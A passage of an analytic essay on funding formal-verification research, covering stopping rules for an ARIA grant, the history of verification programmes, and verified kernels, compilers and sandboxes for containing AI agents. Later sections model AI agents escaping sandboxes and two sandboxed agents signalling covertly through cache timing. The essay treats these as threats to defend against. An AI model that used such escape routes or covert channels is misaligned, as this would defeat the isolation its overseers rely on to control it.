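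The funder then needs a measurement for each one. For the machine learning grant, the best would have been to test every major new general-purpose model on a set of the tasks the team would be paid to solve. Dalrymple relied on broader measures of capability, but he was right to wait for a trend over several models instead of reacting to one. For gatekeepers, the funder could track whether models with dangerous abilities are available without safeguards, and whether any government or leading developer is seriously considering an agreement.

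Under a good stopping rule, a funder compares the date when the grant would deliver with the date when the same thing is likely to exist without it. The funder should stop if the grant would deliver later, or too little earlier to be worth the money. It should check just before each large commitment, when stopping wastes the least money and work. ARIA's phases made this possible, since it had paid for proposals but had not yet awarded the £18 million. Even so, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) dates the posting of the final call to 27 June, so applicants may have spent months on bids for a grant that was withdrawn. A scheduled check in September might have spared them some of that work. Somebody outside the programme should take part in these checks, because the director may not realise that stopping is allowed, and at ARIA the technology officer was the one who raised it.

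Deciding what to keep is harder, because people depend on every project. ARIA honoured its existing contracts and considered extensions only for a few application teams that had made exceptional progress. This protects researchers who took jobs in good faith and limits spending on work that has lost its original purpose. Beyond existing contracts, the funder can ask whether a project would win a grant if it applied today under the new aims.

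The same question applies to money freed by a cancellation. Ammann explains why tooling was a better use of the £18 million than machine learning, but she does not compare it with uses outside the programme, such as rewriting vulnerable software in safer languages. The new work also needs a test that it could fail. The red team provides one for the cybersecurity projects. For the toolkit, ARIA could count how many blue teams that are free to use something else have chosen it by November 2027.

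## What earlier formal methods programmes produced when their main aims were not met

ARIA's cybersecurity projects are too new to show how often a programme of this kind leaves something useful behind, but older programmes can supply a base rate. Since the 1970s, researchers have set out to build operating systems with proven security, a compiler that proves programs correct, and a machine-checked library of all important mathematics. They achieved none of these on the terms they first set. What others later used, and how much of it the programmes caused, is evidence for q and c in the funder's estimate.

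### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at the same time, and the American military wanted to keep secrets on computers that people without clearance also used. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of computers secure enough for this cost $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. The programme's central idea was the security kernel, a small program that checks every request for data. If engineers could prove the kernel correct, security would no longer depend on the rest of the operating system.

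*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how slowly early work on provably secure systems went. The research institute SRI began work on PSOS, a "provably secure operating system", in 1973. Seven years later it had a 400-page specification, and the project's own report suggested that the P might stand for "potentially". A team in Los Angeles verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel and never finished. In 1982 the Defense Department cancelled Autodin II, a secure network that had been the subject of a court dispute over the meaning of "formal specification". One team completed its proofs for a program of just over 4,000 lines, but a trained specialist on that project verified two to six lines a day, and probably fewer than 200 people had the training.

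In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of commercial systems, known as the Orange Book. To reach A1, the top class, a company had to prove that its design met a formal definition of security, but not that its code followed the design. Officials expected to add a class for proofs about code but never did. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Only four were at A1, while 61 were in the three lowest classes. The first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even.

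Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel never reached the market. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues) describes a design that aimed for an A1 security rating but ran the company's standard operating systems, so customers could have kept their software. Digital conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but full trials outside the company began only in late 1989. By then its hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, much of the market had moved to workstations, and the kernel lacked support for Ethernet. Export controls would have hampered sales even to NATO allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it because he thought the market was too small.

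The Orange Book's most widely used legacy is the set of features it required for class C2, such as audit logs and access permissions that users can set, which are now common. Most large vendors sought C2, which required no proofs, and some of the demand came from a 1987 policy that made agencies use C2 systems for national security information. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He also reports that when people began hunting for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better than others.

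The military's money also supported proof tools, some of which lasted. SRI's early work relied on the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, and Hoare and Misra's *Verified software* (2005) gives its successor, ACL2, as an example of a mature program verifier. But Stephen Walker, who had led the department's computer security effort, complained that officials held the tools back. He said they made developers convert the tools to run on Multics, an operating system for large shared computers, while everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines, and then restricted who could use them.

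### Hoare's verifying compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run. In the 1960s computer scientists suggested that it could also prove the code correct, but they gave up in the 1970s. Tony Hoare revived the idea in 2003 in *The Verifying Compiler*. He would count the project a success if such a compiler checked millions of lines of open-source software and then became a standard part of a widely used programming toolset. The spillover argument in this field is at least as old as that paper, because one of Hoare's criteria for a challenge of this size was that the work should be useful "even if the project as a whole fails".

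Hoare and Misra proposed a more measurable goal of one million lines of verified code within 20 years, using more than 1,000 person-years of work. They expected verification to take a little over half of that effort. Each person would therefore verify at most about 2,000 lines per year, or nine per working day, which is not much faster than specialists worked in the early 1980s.

*The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) set a 15-year deadline for a comprehensive theory of programming, a single coherent set of tools, and verified programs that could replace those in service. When the 15 years were up, Shankar, one of the co-authors, was still describing work that "lays the foundation" (*The Verified Software Programme*, 2022). ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to work with several proof systems, so the tools have not merged either. For new programs, Dafny comes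 close to the verifying compiler Hoare proposed, but he also wanted to check existing code in the languages people already used.

Companies eventually adopted some of these methods. In December 2025 Amazon announced a small kernel that isolates customers from one another on its cloud servers. Paulson, who worked on the project and helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, reports in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) that the work took three years and 260,000 lines of Isabelle. The team proved that a core part of the kernel keeps data confidential and intact, which is close to what the Air Force panel had wanted 53 years earlier.

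It is hard to give Hoare's challenge much credit for this. The 2007 manifesto acknowledges only two grants, both from the US National Science Foundation, and Hoare had described a grand challenge as a focus for research that scientists "wish to pursue in any case". If they would have done the research anyway, the challenge itself added little, however valuable the research was. The best-known verified systems of the following years, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, came from teams with their own projects.

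### A library of all mathematics

*The QED Manifesto* (1994) proposed a computer system containing all important mathematics, with every proof checked by machine. It called for hundreds of mathematicians but had no budget, and suggested only that funders could begin by concentrating existing projects. Harrison (1996) thought it might take a collaboration on the scale of the Human Genome Project. After workshops in 1994 and 1995, the project seems to have died out around 1996, according to nLab's *The QED Project*.

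In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk found that mathematicians were not regularly using the kind of system the manifesto proposed. Very few people worked on formalisation, and a finished formal proof had no further use that would have attracted more. Formal proofs also looked like computer code, which most mathematicians do not enjoy reading. Researchers had still formalised 77 theorems from an arbitrary list of 100 well-known ones. Wiedijk estimated that formalising undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than 100 person-years.

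Mathematicians began to take an interest about a decade later, when Kevin Buzzard recruited large numbers of them to Lean. In 2022 a proof assistant confirmed a new result that a Fields medallist had been unsure about. QED's supporters had wanted something like this, but their project probably did little to cause it. Jones (2009) had thought from the start that people should keep working with existing proof tools, and says in *The QED Manifesto today* that this is in effect what happened.

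The QED Manifesto answers the objection that QED would divert resources from verifying hardware and software. It argues that people doing this verification would eventually have to describe the continuous world that computers act on, and would need formal mathematics to do it. Designers of guaranteed safe AI need formal mathematics today for the same reason.

The mathematics was first applied to chips. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost nearly half a billion dollars. By 1996 Harrison, then a doctoral student, had formalised enough of the theory of real numbers to verify the arithmetic that such chips perform. His 2014 talk *QED* lists him as an Intel employee.

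### Model checking and solvers in industry

The Pentium recall also helps explain why verification reached chips before most software. A company can rarely fix a chip with an update, so a missed fault costs more. Mike Gordon, who led the development of the HOL proof assistant at Cambridge, had a simpler explanation, that hardware is easier to verify.

Much of the industrial work relied on model checkers and solvers, automatic tools that remove the need to write proofs by hand. A model checker, which is a type of tool dating from the early 1980s, explores every state that a finite model of a design can reach. It looks for a state that breaks a stated rule, such as two processors changing the same piece of memory at once. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there, which an engineer can use as a bug report. A solver searches for values that make a logical formula true or shows that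 none exist.

By 2007 Hoare and colleagues could report that verification was used extensively in hardware design and to some extent in industry on device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control equipment such as printers. Some basic steps in automated proof had become about a thousand times faster in ten years, on top of the gains from faster computers. Model checking reached routine industrial use within 25 years of the first model checkers.

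Model checking has the best record of any case here, but it is a poor precedent for a programme with one grand aim. It had no single budget or deadline, and industrial users mostly used it to check narrow properties instead of trying to prove whole systems correct. Its success suggests that q is higher when buyers are already losing money to the faults that the tool finds. SCOMP and the VAX kernel had too few such buyers.

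### Counting the dead ends

The people who write a field's history are often those whose work succeeded. Paulson says openly that he wants to demonstrate his community's progress, so the more achievements the better. That is a fair aim for a history, but a funder who estimated q from such a history would conclude that nearly everything eventually becomes useful.

A better sample comes from a list of projects chosen without regard to their outcomes. Lipner names four secure operating systems that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was helping to fund in the late 1970s. By 1990 only SCOMP had passed an evaluation in one of the three highest classes, and it lost money. If a funder starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, one success in four gives an estimate of (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or one in three, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is between 5 and 72 per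 cent. Four cases are too few to narrow that range, but they make a q of 0.9 hard to defend.

Assessing a programme too early can also miss later results. In 1997 MacKenzie and Pottinger saw no immediate prospect that commercial buyers would demand formally verified security products. They were right about the next few years, but Amazon announced its kernel 28 years later. A funder who values only results within ten years should still count the 1970s kernels as failures.

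Some unsuccessful projects produce useful parts that nobody planned. Cambridge LCF, a proof assistant that Paulson completed around 1985, never caught on because people disliked its logic. But it came with a much faster compiler for the programming language ML. Gordon's group put that compiler into HOL, which engineers then used to verify chip designs. An estimate of a project's value based only on its planned deliverables would miss such benefits, so it is probably a little low.

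A success can usually be traced to several earlier projects, each of which deserves a little of the credit. Amazon's kernel resembles the one the Air Force panel imagined, but its engineers used Isabelle, which grew out of British research on LCF. Isabelle's developers took some ideas from the Boyer–Moore prover, so the American programme deserves some credit too, though probably not much.

### Long lags and faster AI

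The delays in these cases are long enough to decide whether a spillover counts at all.

| Starting point | Later result | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge LCF's compiler, 1985 | Part of the HOL88 proof assistant, 1988 | 3 |
| Orange Book criteria, 1983 | Target date for agencies to use C2 systems, 1992 | 9 |
| Paulson's hope of formalising the prime number theorem, 1982 | A proof in Isabelle, 2005 | 23 |
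| *The QED Manifesto*, 1994 | Machine confirmation of new research mathematics, 2022 | 28 |
| Isabelle, 1986 | Amazon's verified kernel, 2025 | 39 |
| Plan for a proven security kernel, 1972 | Amazon's verified kernel, 2025 | 53 |

A funder with a ten-year horizon would count only the first two precedents, and the second involved no proof. If general AI is likely to arrive within ten years, most of the precedents give little reason to expect useful results in time.

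AI may now be able to do the work that caused the delay. At two to six lines a day, verifying a 4,000-line program took three to nine person-years. Judging by the zlib proof and the Dafny benchmark, this labour is now a much smaller obstacle for software with a clear specification.

AI might also make verified products easier to sell. Verification and evaluation took so long that secure systems were expensive and out of date by the time they were released. Few people bought them, which raised the price of each copy further. Faster proofs would reduce the initial delay and expense. AI could also give formal mathematics the practical use that Wiedijk found it lacked, because anyone who receives a proof from an AI they don't trust needs a way to check it.

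Other obstacles had little to do with proofs. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation by a government centre. Digital's export problem was legal. When Honeywell considered a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over the class below, so the company dropped the formal work. Those customers were content with the slightly less certain product they could already buy. AI that writes proofs faster would not have changed their minds, although a large enough fall in price might have.

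### Using precedents to set q and c

A funder can turn this history into starting values in five steps:

1. Find a list of similar projects that somebody compiled before the results were known, such as an agency's grants from a single year. Include the cancelled ones.
2. Count a project as a success only if people outside the funded team used its result within the funder's time horizon.
3. Add one to the number of successes and two to the number of projects, then divide. This gives a first value for q.
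4. Split the typical delay into proof work, evaluation and adoption. Raise q only for the parts that AI or a committed buyer would shorten.
5. For c, name the group most likely to produce the same thing without the grant, and divide the grant's lead over it by the result's useful life.

In the illustrative grant, secure software had a q of 0.6 and a c of 0.2, and contributed 12 units. With ARPA's four operating systems as the comparison group, q starts at one in three and the contribution falls to 6.7 units. The three spillovers then total 14.4 units, or 14.1 after multiplying by the 98 per cent chance of failure. The full guarantee adds 20, so the grant's total value falls from 39.3 units to 34.1. A funder who expects AI to remove much of the delay might raise q to 0.5, which increases the contribution to 10 units. But if the same AI would let a cloud company build an equivalent component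 one year later, and the component will be useful for ten years, c is 0.1 and the contribution is 5 units.

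## Verified kernels, compilers and runtimes for AI infrastructure

The record of earlier programmes helps a funder set q and c, but not the benefit b, which depends on where a verified component sits in an AI installation. Even a flawless proof prevents nothing if an attacker or a misbehaving agent can bypass the component it covers.

### From a model's output to the outside world

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its billing software. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic for neural networks. Its output is text, and some of that text is a request to run a command. The request passes through several layers before it can affect anything outside:

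1. An accelerator computes the output with code from a machine learning compiler, and a driver hands the result to the rest of the machine.
2. Agent software reads the output and picks out the requested action.
3. An access-rule engine decides whether this agent may take that action.
4. A sandbox runtime executes the command with limited access to files and the network.
5. A kernel or hypervisor keeps the sandbox apart from other programs. A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer.
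6. Cryptographic code identifies the agent to outside services and protects its messages.

| Part | What a proof could establish | What engineers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator driver and firmware | One job cannot read or change another's memory | No public proof for a whole driver and its firmware |
| Machine learning compiler | The compiled model computes the same function | Some individual optimisations |
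| Access-rule engine | It refuses every forbidden request | A model of Amazon's Cedar engine |
| Sandbox runtime | Code inside cannot reach memory outside | The rules of WebAssembly, but no complete commercial runtime |
| Kernel or hypervisor | Programs affect each other only through permitted channels | seL4, and the core of Amazon's isolation engine |
| Ordinary compiler | Compiled code behaves like its source | CompCert, for C |
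| Cryptographic code | It computes the right function | Routines in major browsers |

Cedar is a language for rules such as "this agent may read invoices but not issue refunds". Amazon's engineers proved in Lean that an explicit ban always overrides a permission. The proof covers a model of the engine, and they use random tests to compare the model with the Rust code that customers run. Similarly, researchers have proved that the type rules of WebAssembly, a program format for sandboxes, are sound, but commercial runtimes also contain compilers that lack complete proofs.

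Verification is further ahead in cryptography. Chrome and Firefox have included verified cryptographic routines for years, but these give little protection against an agent that already holds valid keys.

Machine learning compilers rearrange a model's arithmetic to make it faster. A rearrangement that is correct for exact numbers can still change the output slightly because accelerators round their results, so whoever writes the specification must decide how much change to accept. A compiler bug could make the model behave differently from the version the company tested. This matters less for containing an agent, because the later layers should treat every output as potentially hostile anyway.

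### The seL4 theorem

A kernel has full control of the processor, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a design that keeps this privileged code small by running drivers and most other services as ordinary programs. A program can use a region of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token it cannot forge. A sandbox with no capability that leads to the network driver has no permitted way to send anything out.

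Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented a proof that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of its behaviour. The team first wrote a prototype in the language Haskell, which they could translate automatically into Isabelle, and then rewrote it by hand in C to make it fast. One proof connects the prototype's design to the specification, and a second connects the C code to the design. Together they establish that

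behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours in the specification

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. The specification includes no crashes or reads through invalid pointers, so the C code can't produce them either.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the security proofs that followed. To prove integrity, which means that programs change only what they have authority to change, the team could reason about the short specification instead of the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, roughly a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof. Confidentiality was harder to prove because, if a specification permits two outcomes, code can leak a secret by choosing between them based on it and still meet the specification. The team first had to remove those choices from the specification,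 and the whole confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness proof | 20.5, including 9 on general tools |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled code against the C code | 2 |
| Proof for a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C. According to its developers at Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of them and took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code it covered. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

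The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need eight person-years and spend $127 per line. That is about twice the cost of ordinary engineering, but well below the $1,000 per line that is the industry's rule of thumb for a security certificate that demands less proof.

The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest. Many were simple slips. For instance, an interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. The verified kernel was only about 10% slower at passing a message than a similar unverified kernel on the same hardware, taking 227 processor cycles compared with 206.

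### Outside the seL4 proof

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that a downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily verified, because the proofs cover only some configurations. A verified kernel will also enforce a bad design. If an engineer gives an agent's sandbox a capability for the payroll database, the agent can read the payroll even though the kernel's proofs still hold.

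The seL4 project says its proof assumes the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of boot code and the management of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor. People have reviewed this code by hand. The proof also doesn't apply if faulty hardware or a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory. Most AI servers have many processor cores, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists methods for verifying code that runs on several cores at once as future work.

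Programs can also exploit timing leaks deliberately. When one program reads memory, it changes what the caches hold, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, notes that the Spectre attacks extract data this way. Two AI agents in separate sandboxes could use the same method to communicate without any capability connecting them. The confidentiality theorem would remain true because its model of the hardware has no clock. The seL4 researchers want the kernel to clear the shared state whenever it switches between programs, but the x86 and ARM processors they evaluated had no instruction for clearing some of it.

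The most serious assumption for AI may be the one about direct memory access. Accelerators, disks and network cards usually read and write memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proof applies only if no such device misbehaves, for example by overwriting the kernel. Unlike an ordinary driver, the driver of such a device can break the kernel's security, so engineers have to verify it too. Many machines have hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. This makes the driver less dangerous but adds that hardware, and the code that configures it, to the trusted base.

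### Amazon's isolation engine

Amazon announced its kernel, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in December 2025. It made the engine generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026), where customers get it automatically. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the existing hypervisor did too much to be practical to verify, so engineers moved isolation into a separate engine and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' data. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines start and when they run, but it must go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's memory, and the engine checks every request. This resembles the gatekeeper design, in that a small verified part limits the damage that the complicated part's decisions can do.

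The confidentiality proof uses a property called noninterference: if two states of the machine look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same afterwards. For example, a program might set a public number to 1 only if a private number is 1. Two machines that differed only in the private number would then end up with different public numbers, so an observer could work out the private one. The proof rules out such steps, except where the specification permits the information to flow.

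According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proof in 2026 covers the main calls for managing virtual machines, the calls for turning virtual processors on and off, and part of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of devices on PCI, the standard connection for accelerators. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi adds that the proof depends on a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes defending against timing leaks by sharing fewer resources between customers, which is sensible engineering but not a formal proof.

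Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and companies run most large models on accelerators. But the commands a coding agent issues mostly need general-purpose processors. Amazon's engine could therefore contain the agent's sandbox even if the model runs on a machine without that protection.

Columbia Engineering (2021) announced SeKVM, a hypervisor with a security proof that covers several processors at once. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names two earlier academic projects, SeKVM and seL4, among the inspirations for Amazon's project. A new grant for a similar hypervisor would still have a low c, because Amazon is already extending its own.

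### CompCert and the compiler tests

A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler translates the code wrongly. The seL4 team dealt with this by checking the translation of one kernel, while CompCert's developers proved a theorem that covers every program their compiler accepts. The theorem, as given in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is roughly that if the compiler turns source program S into compiled program C, and S runs with behaviour B without performing an undefined operation, then C also runs with behaviour B. Behaviour here means whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world.

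CompCert's theorem has two gaps that matter to buyers. It guarantees nothing about a program that performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. It also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will accept a given program, so a compiler that rejected every program would still satisfy it.

The first version translated code in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. For most passes, the developers proved the translation correct directly. One pass assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, and a good method for this is hard to prove correct. The developers left that method unverified and instead proved the correctness of a simple checker, which stops compilation if two variables that must stay separate share a register. The development took 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and about three person-years. On Leroy's tests, the compiled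 code was 12 per cent slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimisation level.

The best independent evidence comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Its developers compiled the programs with several compilers and compared the programs' output. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. They also found bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. Six of these silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. Two more came from an incomplete formal description of PowerPC instructions, although the assembler caught the resulting errors. The developers never found a wrong-code bug in CompCert's optimising passes, where every other compiler they tested had them. After about six years of processor time, they had found none anywhere in the development version of early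 2011.

CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs, so a raw bug count would overstate the benefit of its proof. The location of its bugs is better evidence that the proof worked. Later bugs were also in parts the proof doesn't check. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order and two others whose formal descriptions omitted a side effect. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) confirms that some past bugs could have produced incorrect code without warning.

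Adoption has been slow and mostly in industries that already pay for certification. The CompCert project first released its compiler publicly in March 2008, but no manufacturer's use of it earned formal credit towards certifying critical avionics software until March 2026, for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. A nuclear control platform also uses CompCert, and its engineers avoid all the extensions that lack proofs, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool for verifying C code. The tool still depends on the ordinary compiler Clang, because when its developers tried CompCert, it did not support many of their users' processors.

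CompCert has since added support for more processors, but it does not compile for GPUs. In an AI installation, it would suit small, stable pieces of C code that everything else depends on, such as a monitor that can cut an agent's network connection.

### Accelerator drivers and firmware

The accelerator is the largest gap in verification. Its driver is a big program with access to sensitive memory, and its firmware, the software that runs on the device itself, is usually secret. Both change with each generation of chips. To verify them, engineers would need a formal model of the chip, and outsiders can't write a reliable one without the manufacturer's help. AWS states that "by design" its operators have no mechanism for accessing data that customers send to an accelerator. Customers may have good reason to believe this, but the published proofs for the isolation engine do not yet cover it.

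Companies can reduce the risk from unverified accelerator drivers by running the model on one machine and its commands on another that has no accelerator. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox then has no accelerator driver to attack. This works for an agent that fixes billing software, but not for one that does machine learning research, which has to run its own code on accelerators. Verified software is therefore currently worst at containing the agents that AI companies use to develop new models.

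### The cost of changing verified code

A proof applies to one version of a program, so somebody must repair the proof when the program changes. The seL4 team automatically checks the proof after every change to find which parts no longer hold. Klein and colleagues report how much work several kinds of change required.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
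| Small local optimisation | About a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day to write | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | Several person-months to write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| New single-use capabilities | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The number of lines a change touches is a poor guide to how much proof work it will need. The new capabilities were a small addition, but they broke several invariants (facts that must remain true after every operation), and the team had to prove those again across the whole kernel. On the other hand, code that already meets its specification needs no bug fixes.

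Suppose a component's first proof took six person-years. If its developers make one change a year like the new capabilities and four like the combined call, upkeep would take at most 13 person-months a year. At that rate, total upkeep would exceed the work of the first proof in the sixth year. A grant that pays only for the first proof may therefore leave behind a verified version that nobody uses. Cryptographic routines are safer to fund in this respect, because the function they compute rarely changes. Agent software is risky to fund because its developers are still working out what it should do.

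Amazon's model and proofs grew from 260,000 to 330,000 lines between December 2025 and mid-2026. With AI, much of this kind of work could take little human effort, but people will still have to review any changes to the specifications.

### Judging a component's worth

An agent can do damage without breaking the kernel if it has permission to do it. For example, if its credentials let it delete a customer database, it can send a valid command through a perfect sandbox and over a perfectly encrypted connection. A funder should therefore first ask which routes attackers or agents would take, and how many of them pass through the component being verified.

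Some agents blocked from one escape route will find another. Suppose a company expects half of agent escapes to come through overly broad permissions, 20 per cent through the sandbox runtime, 20 per cent through accelerator drivers and 10 per cent through the kernel. A verified kernel whose proof covers four-fifths of the relevant faults would block 8 per cent of escapes. If half of the blocked agents then find another way out, the kernel would prevent only 4 per cent. Tighter permissions might prevent more escapes without requiring a proof.

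The rest of the trusted base limits the benefit. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of components, components with no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. Bugs in the tools are already rare, and Lean's creator says in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that two of Lean's proof checkers have been verified. Components with no formal model deserve most of a funder's attention. If a verified access-rule engine runs on an ordinary operating system, an attacker who controls that system can ignore the engine's decisions.

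These judgements can then go into the funder's formula. If preventing every escape is worth 100 units, the verified kernel has a b of 4. With a q of 0.5, and a c of 0.1 because Amazon is doing similar work, a grant for it is worth 0.2 units. An accelerator driver whose proof would cover half of the relevant faults would block 10 per cent of escapes, but prevent only 5 per cent once agents try other routes, so its b is 5. Its q is only 0.1 because success is much less likely, but its c is 0.6 because few others are attempting it. The grant is worth 0.3 units. All these numbers are illustrative, and a modest change to any of them could reverse the ranking. The driver scores higher only because of its c, so the funder should next ask accelerator manufacturers what they already plan to verify, and whether they would give an outside team the documents it needs.

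## Proving security properties of widely used software

Supporters of provable safety research cite secure software more often than any other side benefit. A flaw in a common library exposes every machine that runs it, including machines at AI companies, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. The best evidence that such proofs make software harder to attack comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, which rebuilt the software of a few vehicles, and from a 2026 study in which an AI wrote proofs about 123 existing libraries.

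### The HACMS vehicles

By 2011 researchers had shown that they could take over an ordinary car without touching it. One attack used a song file that played normally on a computer but overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player, which then ran the attackers' code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA tried to rule out such flaws.

In the programme's tests, attackers worked remotely but knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code. Researchers developed their methods on open-source vehicles, then transferred them to restricted ones. The aircraft team used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional hackers spent six weeks testing the vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter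 in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

Over the next 16 months, the researchers wrote about 80,000 lines of new software for the quadcopter, much of it in Ivory, a restricted language that generates C code without memory errors. These errors occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. The researchers proved that the system was free of memory errors, dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

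For a harder test, the researchers put unverified Linux and camera software on the same computer as the verified code, separated the two with seL4, and gave the red team full control of the Linux side. During a flight, the red team destroyed the camera software but could not escape its partition or disrupt the flight. The helicopter withstood the same kind of attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. This is the HACMS test most like containing an AI agent, because the attacker started inside the machine. In the final phase, a verified geofence kept the helicopter inside its permitted area even after a maintenance worker loaded malicious software.

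It is harder to tell how much the proofs contributed to the quadcopter's improved security. The original had no security at all, and the researchers also gave it message authentication, a new operating system and a better processor. Careful engineers working without proofs might have stopped the first attack too, and Fisher and colleagues report no comparison with a vehicle rebuilt that way. The programme also addressed only flaws in code, so weak passwords, faulty hardware and radio jamming remained threats.

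Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because its required properties are hard to find in the program and its documentation, and its developers did not write it with proofs in mind. Following this advice would limit the benefit mostly to new programs, even though most of the software that attackers encounter is old.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, report in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. In fuzzing, a computer tries enormous numbers of inputs on a library and records the crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input, which can be any sequence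 of bytes, to the library.

A harness already contains a rough specification, because its programmer has decided which functions to call and what counts as a failure. The team could therefore convert fuzz tests into theorems automatically, without digging the properties out of each library. Each theorem has roughly this form:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test run on x exits normally.

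A crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code) would make the theorem false. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests, or about two per library.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. They are about machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is 375 times the size of the seL4 proofs and specifications in 2014. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions was about 600,000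 lines long.

If a library has a bug that violates the theorem being proved, the proof can't be completed, and the step where it fails can help locate the bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

In two cases, the proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. This rules out a compressor that leaves its data unchanged, which the earlier Lean theorem about zlib would have allowed. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team compared this interpreter with CPython, the standard interpreter and the practical reference for Python's behaviour, on more than 1.7 million random programs.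 The two agreed on 99.95 per cent, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

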